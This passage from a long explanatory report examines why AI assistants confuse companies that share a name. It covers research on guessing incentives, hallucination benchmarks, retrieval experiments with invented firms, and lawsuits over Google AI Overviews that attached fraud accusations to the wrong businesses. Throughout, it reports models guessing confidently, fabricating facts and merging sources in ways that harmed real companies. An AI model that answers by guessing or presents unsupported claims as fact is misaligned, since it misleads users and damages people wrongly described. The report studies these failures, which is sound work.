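This last step is an inference from tests on people's names in one small model from 2024. The Anthropic researchers found that they had to push the features far beyond their normal strength to change the answers, and that switching on the unfamiliar-name features did not make the model refuse to answer about Jordan. They concluded that they had found only part of the mechanism. Other researchers have found similar features in Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, so such features aren't unique to Claude. *entity recognition feature steering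 in gemma 2 2b* reports that in Arabic, Gemma confidently placed the Eiffel Tower in Dubai, and that the features worked in the same way on this false belief, so a model can evidently recognize a name without having the right facts about it.

### Training that rewards guessing

Kalai and colleagues, three of whom work at OpenAI, argue that the usual ways of training and testing models encourage them to guess.

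The first concerns the initial stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Some facts follow no pattern. Nobody can work out a stranger's birthday, or the year in which a kitchen fitter started trading, from other facts. For facts of this kind, the researchers prove that

error rate ≥ share of facts seen exactly once − small corrections,

provided that the model is well calibrated, which roughly means that the probabilities it gives to statements match how often they are true. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. One of the corrections depends on how many wrong answers are plausible. It is about half a percentage point for birthdays, which have 364 wrong answers, but it swallows the whole result for a yes-or-no question. A small firm's founding year may well appear in a single directory entry,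 while a large company's appears in hundreds of articles.

The second part explains why the model still guesses after later training, which is meant to make it more truthful. Suppose two models take a test on the founding years of 100 companies. Model A has learned 60 of them and declines to answer the other 40. Model B has learned the same 60 and guesses the rest, getting 8 right and 32 wrong.

| Scoring rule | Model A | Model B |
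|---|---|---|
| One point for each right answer, no penalty | 60 | 68 |
| One point off for each wrong answer | 60 | 36 |
| Nine points off for each wrong answer | 60 | −220 |

Under the first rule, the model that made 32 false statements wins. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular tests and found that nine grade answers simply as right or wrong, with no credit for "I don't know". They propose telling the model to answer only if it is more than t confident, and taking off t/(1 − t) points for each mistake. With a chance p of being right, a guess then has an expected score of

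p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t),

which is positive only when p is greater than t. The one-point penalty corresponds to t = 50%, and the nine-point penalty to t = 90%.

The arithmetic is correct, but it shows only that guessing raises scores. The researchers do not directly measure how much the pursuit of high scores influences the way developers build commercial models.

Their account also predicts fabrication more directly than confusion. They asked a DeepSeek model three times for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew, and it gave three different wrong dates. Those guesses had no basis, whereas for Smith Ltd the Cork firm's founding year is the obvious guess because it is already attached to the name. The incentive to guess may explain why the model answers at all, and the shared name may explain why it gives another company's facts.

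### How often current models guess

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test of factual recall from an independent evaluation firm, penalizes wrong answers. Its main score adds a point for a right answer, takes one off for a wrong answer and ignores refusals, much like the middle row of the table above. The firm also publishes what it calls a hallucination rate,

wrong answers ÷ (wrong answers + partial answers + refusals).

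This is the share of questions a model answered wrongly, out of all the questions it didn't answer correctly. Lucky guesses count as correct answers, so the measure excludes them.

In autumn 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest rate at 4%, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon at 11% and Cohere's Command A+ at 14%. The rate can be far higher in models that have learned more facts. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy at 68% and a main score of 46, which implies that it answered about 22% of the questions wrongly, or roughly two-thirds of those it didn't get right. Gemini 4 Carbon had a higher main score of 54, and its figures imply that it answered about 59% of the questions correctly and about 5% wrongly. On these figures, Carbon would be the safer model for a company worried about false descriptions, although it has learned less.

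OpenAI's models improved quickly from a poor starting point. In September, on the previous version of the test, Artificial Analysis (2026) measured a rate of 51% for GPT-6 Astra at maximum effort, down from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol. LLM Listed may have tested a model from the GPT-5.6 generation in August. If so, ChatGPT would seldom have admitted ignorance on any questions it answered from memory.

The best models have improved since Artificial Analysis (2025) launched the test in November 2025, when the leaders scored only slightly above zero. The gain is probably larger than the scores suggest, because the October 2026 version dropped questions that had become too easy. Rates also ranged from 4% to about two-thirds among models from the same season, so frequent guessing is avoidable. Developers can train a model to decline to answer, and some have gone much further than others in doing so.

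The test covers business, law, health, software and other subjects, but it has no separate rate for questions about particular companies. It also counts all wrong answers the same way, whether the model invented the fact or took it from something with a similar name.

### What this predicts for companies

Nearly all of this evidence concerns people, places and other things that have been written about extensively. Every person in Scientist QA has a Wikipedia article, and the only experiment on organizations covered 40 of them and used a Llama model from 2023. Any conclusion about a small business, such as a kitchen fitter in Leeds, is therefore an inference from this evidence.

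The safest prediction is that models answering from memory make more mistakes about small firms. *PhantomBench* (2026), a test built on concepts that don't exist, cites several earlier studies that found models fabricate more about rarer concepts. It also finds that models treat rare and nonexistent concepts similarly. The audits also found more mistakes about smaller companies, although search may have affected their results.

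If this account is right, a model asked about a small firm with a unique name should mostly decline to answer or make something up, while a model asked about a small firm that shares its name with a better-known company should more often describe that company. The mistakes Waikay found with nissan.com fit this prediction, as the car maker is far better known than Uzi Nissan's computer business. But none of the audits compared small firms that have a namesake with small firms that don't. An auditor could easily do so by turning off web search and asking about both groups, first by name alone and then with the town and trade added. Adding the town and trade should help a good deal, but least where the other company is much better documented.

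The mistakes should also run mostly in one direction. Models should describe the Leeds fitter as a payroll company far more often than they describe the payroll company as a kitchen fitter. This prediction is less certain, because fame did not have that effect in Scientist QA.

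## Experiments with search results and invented companies

A web search should prevent many of these mistakes, because an assistant that reads the Leeds firm's own page doesn't have to rely on a name the firm shares with the payroll company. But assistants sometimes answer without searching, even when they can. *The Attribution Crisis in LLM Search Results* (2025), from the AI Disclosures Project, covers about 14,000 logged conversations with search-enabled models. Gemini gave 34% of its answers, and GPT-4o 24%, without explicitly fetching any web page.

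An assistant that searches can still fail in three ways. It may find the wrong page, such as the Cork firm's website. It may find the right page but misread it, or take the answer from another page in the same results. It may also rely on an unreliable page, such as a directory that lists the Leeds firm with the Cork firm's telephone number. Even if the assistant repeats that listing accurately, it sends the customer to the wrong company.

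Auditors of a live product can rarely tell these failures apart because they don't see everything the assistant retrieved. Researchers can separate them by choosing which pages the assistant receives.

### Similar documents side by side

Seekr, an American company that sells AI software to businesses and governments, published such a test in November 2026. *Study finds AI can use wrong document despite retrieval* (Sugue, 2026) reports that Seekr asked two models, Meta's Llama-3.3-70B and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B, 80 questions about US Treasury financial statements. The statements for different years look much alike. Seekr tested each model under three conditions, which the table shows alongside an equivalent test for Smith Ltd.

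| What the model received | Equivalent for Smith Ltd of Leeds | Llama correct | Qwen correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the correct statement | Only the Leeds firm's page | 95.0% | 92.5% |
| The correct statement and similar ones from other years | The Leeds firm's page and the Cork firm's page | 85.0% | 87.5% |
| The results of a search across all the statements | The results of a search for "Smith Ltd" | 37.1% of answered questions | 30.4% of answered questions |

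Each condition adds a way for the model to answer incorrectly. A model given only the correct statement can misread it, which happened in 5% to 7.5% of cases if Seekr's answer key was right. If it is also given similar statements, it can answer from the wrong year. If the statements come from a search, the correct one may be missing.

The evidence for a drop in the second condition is stronger for Llama, which went from 76 right answers to 68, than for Qwen, which went from 74 to 70. If the extra statements had no effect, an answer that changed would be as likely to go from wrong to right as from right to wrong. Four changes would then all go in the same direction one time in eight, and eight changes one time in 128. The evidence is weaker if some answers also changed from wrong to right.

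Seekr attributes most of the much larger fall in the third condition to the search step, which often returned the wrong statement. A rough calculation shows how often. Suppose that a model never answers correctly without the right statement, and that with it the model does as well as in the second condition. Then

share correct = share of questions for which the search found the right statement × accuracy with that statement.

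As a share of answered questions, the rate is 44% for Llama (0.371 ÷ 0.85) and 35% for Qwen (0.304 ÷ 0.875). These rates are specific to Seekr's search software and a collection of near-identical documents, so they don't predict how often ChatGPT would miss the Leeds firm's website. But they suggest that finding the right page can be a much bigger problem than reading it.

Seekr also tried to trace which document had shaped each answer, because an accuracy score can't show this. If the Smith Ltds in Leeds and Cork both have 12 staff, an assistant that reads the Cork firm's page will give the correct number for the Leeds firm by luck. The Decoder's *AI models often give the right answers but point to the wrong sources* describes CiteVQA, a test from Peking University and the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory that gives no credit for a correct answer with the wrong source.

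### Two firms in one set of results

Suppose a customer asks, "When was Smith Ltd in Leeds founded, and how many people work there?" The search returns three results, each with a title and a line or two of text.

| Title | Text the model receives |
|---|---|
| Smith Ltd: payroll made simple | "Founded in 1998, Smith Ltd pays staff at 4,000 employers." |
| Smith Ltd, Leeds | "Kitchens and bathrooms fitted across West Yorkshire." |
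| Smith Ltd: company profile | "Director: J. Smith. Employees: 45." |

The search results include the right page, which is easy to recognize by the town, but the text shown for it contains neither of the facts the customer wants. The model should open the page or reply that it couldn't find the answer. A model that mixed up the companies would reply that Smith Ltd of Leeds dates from 1998 and employs 45 people, although the founding year belongs to the Cork firm and the headcount comes from a company profile that could describe either firm or a third.

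Seekr's percentages can't simply be applied to companies. Telling companies apart is easier than Seekr's test in that a kitchen fitter and a payroll company differ in more than the year at the top of the page, but harder in that Seekr's correct statement evidently contained the answer nearly every time.

Duane Forrester, a search consultant, calls the merging of two subjects "entity conflation". In *Accurate Facts Can Still Produce a False AI Answer*, he says the system retrieves documents that match a name and some surrounding details, such as a city or an industry, and then writes a single account from all of them. If he is right, two kitchen fitters called Smith Ltd in Leeds and Bradford would be harder to separate than the firms in Leeds and Cork. His main examples are German court cases, which show that such merging happens but not how often.

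### Newer models

Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B are open models from 2024, and nobody seems to have published the same test on models from 2026. The nearest equivalent to Seekr's second condition is Scientist QA, in which newer models rarely confused two similar scientists when given both profiles. The scientists had different names, which made the task easier than distinguishing two companies with the same name. Still, current models probably rarely confuse two companies when given a full page about each.

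They also handle large amounts of text better. Signal65's *Benchmarking Information Retrieval and LLM Hallucination with RIKER* (2026) reports that GPT-5.4, Kimi-K2.5 and several other models stayed above 94% accuracy with 200,000 tokens of material, which is several hundred pages. Accuracy still fell as the text grew longer, and it fell faster on questions that required comparing or combining several documents. An assistant with three short search results has far less to read, so length is unlikely to be why it confuses two companies.

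Errors in live products can have more causes. Petrova (2026) reports in *Over 10 percent of factual claims in Google's AI search summaries* that one in nine claims in Google's AI Overviews lacked support in the cited sources. Some of those claims may misread the right page, but others could have come from the model's memory or a page the summary didn't cite, and an unsupported claim can still be true.

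*Web Retrieval Flusters LLMs*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, breaks down the errors in a test of models that search the web, including GPT-5 and Grok 4. Retrieval failures caused 38.8% of the errors. In another 32.7%, the model found a page on the right topic, but its details didn't answer the question. A page about the wrong Smith Ltd could cause the same kind of error. The researchers also altered some questions to include a false premise. On these, GPT-5 got 19% right and Grok 4 got 70% right. Choosing at random among the six answers would get about 17% right. A customer misled by an earlier answer might ask a question of this kind, such as "How much does the payroll software from Smith Ltd of Leeds cost?" when that company sells none. Newer models have since replaced both GPT-5 and Grok 4, and may handle such questions better.

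### Why a search finds the wrong page

Many retrieval systems cut documents into passages, turn each passage and the question into vectors, and return the passages whose vectors are closest to the question's. Passages with similar wording get similar vectors, even if they concern different companies. Yousuf, Xu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Utilizing Metadata for Better Retrieval-Augmented Generation* that this kind of similarity often fails to distinguish regulatory filings whose language overlaps. They compare it with methods that also use metadata, meaning labels that describe each document. Business directories should cause the same trouble, because they describe every company using the same template.

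Search may put obscure companies at a further disadvantage. Forrester cites 2021 research by Sciavolino and colleagues, who found that vector-based search did much worse than ordinary word matching on questions about particular people, places and organizations, and worked reliably only for common ones. If that still holds, a search will tend to miss the same firms that are missing from the model's memory. But search engines have changed much since 2021, and many now combine both methods.

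### An invented company among real ones

ConsumerAffairs reported in September 2026 that six of nine AI models had recommended an invented company in 94% to 100% of runs. The figures come from a study by Fractl, *Where AI recommendations actually come from* (2026). Fractl gave each model a buyer's question and six search results, each about a different brand. Five of the brands were real competitors, and the other was either a smaller real company or one that Fractl had invented. Fractl also varied the order of the results, the strength of the praise and the instructions to the model, for a total of 672 runs per model.

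| Models | Listed the invented company when told only that they could use the results | Listed it when told to name only companies they were confident exist |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss | 94–100% | 78% |
| GLM, Kimi, DeepSeek, Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94–100% | 0–4% |
| GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 4.8 | 56–65% | 0–4% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 31% | 0–4% |

The 94% to 100% range therefore applies only to the more permissive instructions. Fractl considers these the normal setting for products such as ChatGPT search and Perplexity, but it doesn't show what instructions those products use. Adding a single sentence made eight of the nine models almost stop recommending the invented company.

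ConsumerAffairs also wrote that Claude Fable 5 "consistently" identified the invented company as unverifiable, but Fractl's own figures show that it did not always do so. Fable 5 left the company out with an explicit warning in 69% of runs and listed it in the other 31%. Judging by the study's design, each percentage is based on about 96 runs. The study seems to have used only two invented companies, one selling customer-management software and the other online storage, so Fable 5 might do better or worse with a different pair.

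Making models more cautious can also hurt real companies, a problem few people have written about. Under the stricter instructions, the newest models still recommended the small real brands in 96% to 100% of runs, but some other models became less likely to recommend them. The real brands were software companies such as Attio and pCloud, which were probably in the models' training data. A kitchen fitter in Leeds may look much more like an invented company, and Fractl's result doesn't show that even the newest models would recommend one as readily.

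The experiment measures trust in a page rather than confusion between companies, since the invented company's facts don't belong to any real firm. It is still relevant to confusion because most of the models accepted that a company existed based on one search result, and they would presumably also accept a directory entry that had mixed up two real firms. Fable 5 was sometimes more suspicious. When one result strongly praised Attio, Fable 5 noted that the endorsement came from a single source and advised caution.

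Fractl also tested what happens when the search misses a company, by supplying five competitors' pages but none for the small real brand. The brand then appeared in 0 to 17 of 48 answers, depending on the model. On average, the models added fewer than one brand per answer from memory, although the question allowed eight names and the search results supplied fewer. If a search for a kitchen fitter misses the Leeds firm, the model will seldom add it from memory. A question that names the company may produce different results, but a model that relies this heavily on its search results would be unlikely to reject a page about the wrong Smith Ltd.

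Fractl used artificial search results and didn't measure which pages a live search engine would return. It couldn't test Gemini because of a usage limit. Fractl sells marketing services and tools based on this research, but it wrote down its expectations before running the experiments and published the data, which few firms in its industry do.

Less controlled tests on live products point the same way. PPC Land's *What Ahrefs fake brand experiment actually proved about AI search* covers a December 2025 study in which Ahrefs, a maker of search-marketing software, invented a paperweight company called Xarumei and put 56 questions about it to eight AI platforms. Almost all of them repeated false information from third-party pages, even though the company's official page denied it. The search journalist Roger Montti argued that Ahrefs had missed the real significance of its results. The test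 may exaggerate the risk to an established business, because a real company usually has a history that could mark its own website as the more reliable source, and an invented company has none.

Southern (2026) reports in *AI Search Tools Cited A Made-Up Concept Within A Week, Paper Finds* that four live search tools cited a made-up concept within a week of its appearance online, but the researchers mostly failed to repeat the result with other topics.

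### Forrester's substitution argument

Forrester argued more broadly in Search Engine Journal in September 2026 that a model with little information about a company substitutes the nearest thing its training text covers well, instead of declining to answer. The substitute is usually a competitor, the average company in the trade or an older version of the same company. He distinguishes this from random invention because the training text contains far more about the substitute, so the model should drift toward it every time. A newer model that invents less will still have no information about a company that nobody has written about.

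He describes four forms of substitution, of which only the first would count as company confusion. A model might give a competitor's prices as those of Smith Ltd. It might present facts from three years ago as current, or repeat a claim from one blog post as confidently as one reported by forty sources. It might also apply to Smith Ltd what is generally true of kitchen fitters, which is hard to notice because it is often true of Smith Ltd too.

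Forrester's evidence is indirect. Besides Sciavolino and colleagues, he cites Mallen and colleagues, who found that larger models mainly got better at recalling popular facts, and Longpre and colleagues, who found in 2021 that models often relied on memory instead of the text they were given. His worked example is a marketing article about AI errors, full of quotations and reports that he couldn't trace. It shows that a person or a model filled the gaps in an argument with invented evidence, but not that an assistant described the wrong company. Forrester gives no measured cases of that and asks readers to send him examples because no good public collection exists. He also discloses that he runs a company that measures such things.

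His claim that models don't decline to answer is too strong. AI products often declined when Seer Interactive asked about its own brand, and the best current models seldom guess. Fractl asked Claude Haiku about 12 invented companies, some with names that began with the first syllable of a real brand, and in 48 attempts the model never claimed to know one. Fractl's other results are also hard to reconcile with the finding by Longpre and colleagues, since the nine models it tested relied much more on the supplied pages than on memory. But Longpre and colleagues used a different task, in which the text contradicted what the models had learned.

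Another Fractl test gives some support to the idea that models mix up companies with similar names. Fractl invented a similar name for each of 113 real companies, such as "SignMos" for SignWell, and compared these with invented names that had nothing in common with the originals. Asked to complete a sentence about what SignMos offers, a model answered electronic signature software, which is what SignWell sells. On average, the model linked the similar names more strongly to the real company's trade than the unrelated names. But this was true for only 67 of the 113 companies, where chance would give about 56, and the real name had roughly five times as large an effect. A partly similar name therefore seems to have a weak effect. An identical name should have a stronger one, but Fractl didn't test that.

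Forrester also thinks that auditors ask the wrong questions. Naming a company in the prompt helps the model recall or find information about it, so he expects more substitution when the customer describes a need and the model has to supply the name. Fractl's figures show how much a name helps. Of the 12 companies with the fewest mentions in a large body of training text, Claude Haiku recognized 10 when asked about them by name, but listed only one when asked for 12 companies in the relevant category. It is less clear whether questions that don't name a company also lead to more mistaken identity. Empirank's audit used such questions and found almost no identity errors, but it had already removed the recommendations most likely to contain them.

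## Whether the errors cost companies business: court cases and surveys

If an AI assistant describes Smith Ltd of Leeds, which sells kitchens, as a payroll company, the firm loses business only if a potential customer reads the answer, believes it and goes elsewhere. Harper says that customers do leave in this way, but LLM Listed has published no measurement of it. The most detailed evidence comes from two lawsuits against Google, one by a publishing group in Munich and one by a solar installer in Minnesota. Both companies complained that Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, had attached accusations against other firms to their names. The Munich case has led to a judgment, but the Minnesota case has so far produced detailed allegations and apparently no ruling on whether they are true.

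### The Munich publishers

On 20 January 2026, someone searched Google for the name of a German online shop, Verlagshaus24, together with "Betrugsmasche", meaning a scam. The shop sells the books and magazines of a Munich publishing group with 12 imprints. The AI Overview began, "Yes, Verlagshaus24 (GeraMont Verlag) is known for dubious business practices". It then described subscription traps, repeated demands for money customers had already paid, and frequent name changes. A second search on 26 January produced a new accusation, that the shop billed people for "Premium Gold" packages after phone calls that had never taken place.

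Both overviews cited a law firm's article warning readers about a different company. The article doesn't mention the publishers at all.

Google's autocomplete suggested the word "scam" to people who typed the shop's name, and Google did not dispute this in court. A customer who only wanted the shop's address could therefore have ended up reading about its supposed frauds.

The group and its subsidiary GeraMond, which publishes on technology and history, sent Google a lawyer's letter on 2 February. Google replied the same day that it couldn't process complaints at that email address and referred them to an online form, which they then used. On 10 February, the same search still produced much the same text. Two weeks later, Google asked for more information. By the time of the judgment, Google was showing different overviews, which included an explicit warning not to confuse the shop with the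 dubious company.

Three searches over three weeks produced similar accusations, although the wording varied. The error was therefore more persistent than the lists of recommended brands, which can change from one run to the next.

Munich Regional Court I (2026) granted most of the injunction the publishers wanted. Google faces a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach, and the order isn't limited to Germany. The court ruled on 28 May, the date on the official German text, LG München I (2026). *German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers* (Connor, 2026) dates the ruling to Friday 12 June, but Engadget's *German court holds Google liable for false AI Overview answers* had appeared by 10 June. The news agencies presumably took up the story on 12 June.

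### What the court found to be false

The judges went through the accusations one at a time, and they didn't treat them all alike.

| Accusation | How the court treated it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The publishers have links to certain other companies | A factual claim, untrue on the evidence of an affidavit that Google did not effectively rebut | Banned |
| They run scams or have a reputation for dubious practices | An opinion based mainly on the false link to the other companies | Banned |
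| They lure customers into subscription traps | An opinion with no facts to support it | Banned |
| The group bills people after telephone calls that never took place | A factual claim, clearly taken from the article about another company | Banned |
| They demand payment twice, change names, withhold digital content and ignore enquiries | Damaging factual claims that Google had to prove and did not | Banned |
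| They work with a particular debt collector | A less damaging claim that the publishers had to disprove and did not | Allowed |
| They sell subscriptions and collect payments unethically | A claim that appeared in neither overview | Allowed |

The first four rows are the clearest evidence of company confusion. The fifth is less certain. Google showed the court customer reviews complaining about subscriptions the publishers had not fulfilled, poor service, and changes of name and web address. The judges held that anonymous reviews proved nothing and that Google bore the burden of proof because the accusations were so damaging. They therefore treated the claims as untrue for the purposes of the case, without establishing that no customer ever had such a problem.

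Google's summary seems to have combined complaints that may really have been about the publishers with a warning about someone else. That makes it harder for readers to reject, because a customer who had once waited too long for a magazine might find the rest of the summary believable.

### Whose statement it was

Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks*, calls the falsehood "ordinary enough" but considers the court's theory of liability far from ordinary. Google argued that it only displayed other people's information. German law protects search engines that do so. In 2018 the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, held that a search engine doesn't have to act until someone reports an obvious violation, because search engines can't check every page they list and the internet would be unusable without them.

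The Munich judges held that neither reason applied to AI Overviews. People can find pages without them, from an ordinary list of results. And although Google can't investigate what strangers publish, it can compare its own summary with the pages the summary is based on.

The judges also considered the summary Google's own statement. It answered the question with a "yes", arranged the accusations under headings of its own and advised readers what to do about them. Above all, it contained a connection found in none of the linked pages. Since only Google controls the system that produced this connection, the court held Google directly responsible for it.

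Another argument is particularly relevant to company confusion. If a newspaper prints a lie about Smith Ltd, the firm can take action against the newspaper. But if an AI system merges an accurate page about Smith Ltd with a page that accurately accuses a different firm of fraud, neither page contains a false statement. Smith Ltd can then take action only against the company that runs the AI system. The judges pointed out that if Google were liable only for obvious violations, companies in this position could be left without any effective protection.

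Google also argued that informed users know not to trust AI-generated text blindly and can follow the links. The court replied that the person who makes a statement isn't generally excused because readers can check it. German courts already apply this principle to people who read only the front page of a newspaper. The judges added that AI Overviews would lose much of their usefulness if readers had to check every link.

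Finally, Google said that the disputed text no longer appeared. The court was not satisfied, because Google had given no binding promise to keep the text from returning and couldn't rule out that it would.

The publishers didn't need evidence of lost sales, because they wanted an injunction rather than damages, and the judges found it enough that accusations of fraud were likely to harm a publisher's standing in business considerably. The judgment gives no figure for cancelled subscriptions and mentions no customer who stayed away. It is good evidence that an AI system can make a serious and lasting mistake about a company's identity, but it doesn't establish how much the mistake cost the publishers.

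Google told the press that the vast majority of its overviews are accurate and, as Connor reported, that it would appeal, so the ruling was not final in June. Google's claim about accuracy may well be true and is compatible with the judgment, since a product that is right about nearly every company can still be badly wrong about one.

### Other German rulings

In September 2025, the Frankfurt Regional Court considered a complaint by plastic surgeons about an AI Overview on medical procedures. According to PPC Land, the court rejected their application because the summary was not false when read in full, but it accepted that Google could in principle be liable for an objectively incorrect overview.

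In October 2026, Forrester wrote that two German courts now treat AI answers as the platform's own speech. Munich is evidently one of them. Frankfurt isn't an obvious candidate for the other, since the surgeons lost and their complaint wasn't about a mix-up between two businesses. If a second court has adopted the Munich reasoning, the theory of liability is less unusual than it seemed in June. A second ruling would still be little help in estimating damages, because a court can decide who is responsible for a statement without working out what it cost.

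### Wolf River Electric

The Minnesota case does attach a dollar amount to the mistake. Wolf River Electric, a company in the small city of Isanti, sells and installs solar panels. Its complaint, *LTL LED, LLC v. Google LLC* (2025), alleges that employees discovered in September 2024 that Google was telling people the state's attorney general had sued the company over deceptive sales practices, high-pressure tactics and hidden fees. Wolf River says the attorney general has never sued it.

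The attorney general had sued other companies in the solar business in two separate cases, one in April 2022 against a group of sales companies and one in March 2024 against four lenders that had allegedly charged $35 million in hidden fees. According to the complaint, one version of Google's overview named Wolf River among the solar companies sued in 2022, another listed it among the lenders sued in 2024 (although Wolf River doesn't lend money), and a third implied that it had agreed to a court judgment and that customers had received refunds.

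If the complaint is accurate, the error was mostly company confusion rather than fabrication, because the lawsuits, the dates and many of the accusations were real but involved other companies. Press reports have described the supposed lawsuit as an invention, and PPC Land calls it "non-existent".

Wolf River says in its complaint that two of the sources Google cited, the attorney general's announcement and a radio station's report, never mention it. It says only that the third, a newspaper article on hidden fees in the solar trade, doesn't contain the claims Google drew from it. The article may therefore have mentioned Wolf River in some other connection. If so, Google's system had one page about the right company and two about a lawsuit in the same trade and state. That could help explain the error, because Seekr's models used the wrong financial statement in a similar set-up.

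As in the Munich case, autocomplete steered people toward the false text. Wolf River alleges that people who typed its name would see suggestions such as "Wolf River Electric lawsuit" and "Wolf River Electric lawsuit Minnesota settlement". A note that generative AI is experimental appeared only after they clicked to see more.

### The cancelled contracts

PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI generated claims* reports that sales staff noticed cancellations in late 2024. The complaint describes four customers who left within nine days in March 2025, just before the company sued.

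| Date | What the customer did | Reason, according to Wolf River | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 March | Ended a contract | Lawsuits that appeared when he "Googled" the company | $39,680 |
| 4 March | Turned down a proposal | Online research showing a lawsuit by the attorney general | $26,400 |
| 5 March | Ended a contract, despite reassurance from the chief executive | Google's claims about a lawsuit | $150,000 |
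| 11 March | A non-profit ended a solar and a lighting project | "Several lawsuits in the last year" involving the attorney general | $174,044 |

Together these come to about $390,000, which is the price of the work. The lost profit would be smaller because Wolf River didn't have to buy or install the panels.

Only the first and third entries, worth about half the total, mention Google. The non-profit might have read an AI Overview or heard about the lawsuits from a competitor. On 5 March another customer sent a salesperson a screenshot of one of the overviews. This is the most direct evidence in the complaint that a customer had read the false text, but Wolf River doesn't say whether that customer left.

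Wolf River claims in its complaint that there is "no doubt" about why the four customers left, but a court may well have doubts. Customers back out of expensive solar contracts for many reasons, and it is more comfortable to tell a salesperson about a lawsuit than to admit second thoughts about the price. Still, it would be odd for several people to mention a lawsuit that never existed unless they had read or heard about it somewhere. If Wolf River has reported these conversations accurately, it seems likely to have lost some business because of the error, but how much is far harder to establish.

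Wolf River's loss estimates are far larger than the contracts it lists. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Google Missed Key Deadline in Suit Alleging Google's AI Libeled Business* (2026) quotes a letter in which Wolf River put its 2024 losses at $24.7 million. In June 2025 the company raised its estimate of damages to between $110 million and $210 million.

The four customers in the complaint were worth nearly $98,000 each on average, so $24.7 million in lost contracts would correspond to roughly 250 such customers. That is possible. If Wolf River had lost $390,000 every nine days for a year, the total would have been about $16 million. But the nine days before the lawsuit are not a typical sample, because the company was then looking for examples. All four losses also date from 2025, so none supports the figure for 2024. The higher estimates are even harder to judge because they may include general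 harm to the company's reputation as well as lost contracts.

Comparing Wolf River's cancellation rates before and after the overviews appeared with those of other Minnesota installers would be more informative than a longer list of customers. Wolf River must know its own rates for both periods. If its rate rose sharply while the other installers' rates did not, the false text would be a plausible cause. If every installer's rate rose, perhaps because loans had become more expensive, the case for blaming Google would be much weaker.

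### How a false answer spreads

Wolf River also alleges that the damage spread beyond people who saw the overviews. In February 2025, a Reddit user wrote that the attorney general was suing the company, and another commenter, who had just interviewed for a job there, mentioned "major red flags". Competitors allegedly repeated the claim to customers. Some overviews advised dissatisfied customers to contact the attorney general, and Wolf River says that several did so after reading them.

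These are also allegations, and a Reddit user could have found the claim elsewhere. But they describe a plausible way for an error to outlast the answer that started it. Reddit was a common source in LLM Listed's study. An assistant that retrieved the Reddit discussion would find a page connecting Wolf River with the lawsuit, and it could repeat the error while accurately reporting its source. Complaints to the attorney general might have a similar effect, since an overview that mentioned complaints would then be partly correct.

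### The state of the American cases

Google tried to move the Wolf River case from Minnesota's courts to a federal court. In January 2026 a federal judge sent it back because Google had missed the 30-day deadline. Google had received in March 2025 the letter claiming $24.7 million, but did not act until June. The decision settled only which court should hear the case. No court seems to have ruled since then on whether the overviews were defamatory or how much they cost Wolf River.

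According to the Volokh Conspiracy, a blog written mostly by law professors, Wolf River's case is considerably stronger than some earlier ones of its kind because the company appears not to be a public figure and appears to have evidence of actual losses. In American law, a public figure has to prove that the publisher knew a statement was false or recklessly ignored the possibility, which is difficult when a machine wrote it. A kitchen fitter or a solar installer would normally have less to prove.

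The question that decided the Munich case also matters for American companies, because a federal law generally protects websites from liability for material that somebody else provided. Wolf River therefore argues that Google created the false statements itself rather than passing on what others had written. As in Munich, the evidence is that the cited pages don't contain the claims.

Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, is seeking $15 million from Google over false statements by its AI products. On 24 July, a Delaware Superior Court judge refused Google's request to dismiss the case (*Starbuck v. Google LLC*, 2026). Claims Journal (2026) reports that she left the new legal issues for later. The decision therefore doesn't establish that Google defamed Starbuck, or that AI companies are liable in general. But it suggests that a company with a similar complaint might get far enough to demand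 documents from Google. Those documents could be valuable in themselves, because Google may have records of how often it showed a particular overview, which nobody outside the company can measure.

### Mistakes that never reach a court

PPC Land counted at least six American lawsuits over AI defamation in the two years to November 2025, and not all of them concern companies. The count is a poor measure of how common harmful errors are, because a firm that sues has to discover the false answer, save a copy before it changes, and pay lawyers to take on one of the largest companies in the world. That would not be worthwhile for a kitchen fitter who has lost two jobs to such an error.

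Most cases of confusion wouldn't qualify anyway, because they aren't defamatory. If ChatGPT tells a customer that Smith Ltd of Leeds, a kitchen fitter, sells payroll software, the customer will look for another fitter but think no worse of the firm. Legal protection can fail even against more unpleasant claims. The publishers lost on the claim about the debt collector in Munich because they hadn't shown it to be untrue.

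The lawsuits therefore over-represent accusations of fraud, while the audits count every kind of mix-up. They also cover different products. The Munich and Minnesota cases concern AI Overviews, which Google shows to people who may only have wanted a list of links. LLM Listed tested four assistants that people choose to consult. A false overview can reach many more people, including some who weren't looking for an AI answer, but someone who chooses to ask ChatGPT about a company may take the answer more seriously.

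In both lawsuits, the false text also appeared in reply to a search about scams or lawsuits. People who make such searches are often about to spend money and want to know whether it is safe. Wolf River's customers had already signed contracts or received proposals. An error at this stage can lose a company a sale that was nearly complete. The same error might cost the company nothing if the person searching had no plans to buy, so dividing the damage in these cases by the number of affected searches would exaggerate the cost of an average mistake.

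### Whether readers check the sources

Google's lawyers argued in Munich that users know they should verify AI-generated text. Users may know this and still not do it, and browsing records can show only whether they do it.

The Pew Research Center, an American polling organization, published such records in July 2025 in *Google users are less likely to click on links when an AI summary appears in the results*. It analysed the browsing of 900 American adults during March 2025, the month Wolf River's four customers left. People clicked an ordinary search result in 8% of visits to results pages with an AI summary, compared with 15% of visits to pages without one. They clicked a link inside the summary in 1% of visits to pages that had one.

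Google shows summaries for some kinds of question more than others, so the difference between 8% and 15% doesn't prove that summaries discourage clicking. A person who asks how many ounces are in a pound, for example, may not need a link. The 1% is more relevant here because it shows that, whatever the cause, people very rarely opened the pages where they could have checked whether a summary was right.

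This doesn't mean that 99% of people believed what they read. Some would have scrolled past the summary, and others may have checked it without using its links, for example with a second search or a phone call. The customer who sent Wolf River the screenshot was in effect checking with the company, as was the customer whose $150,000 contract ended even after the chief executive had denied the claims.

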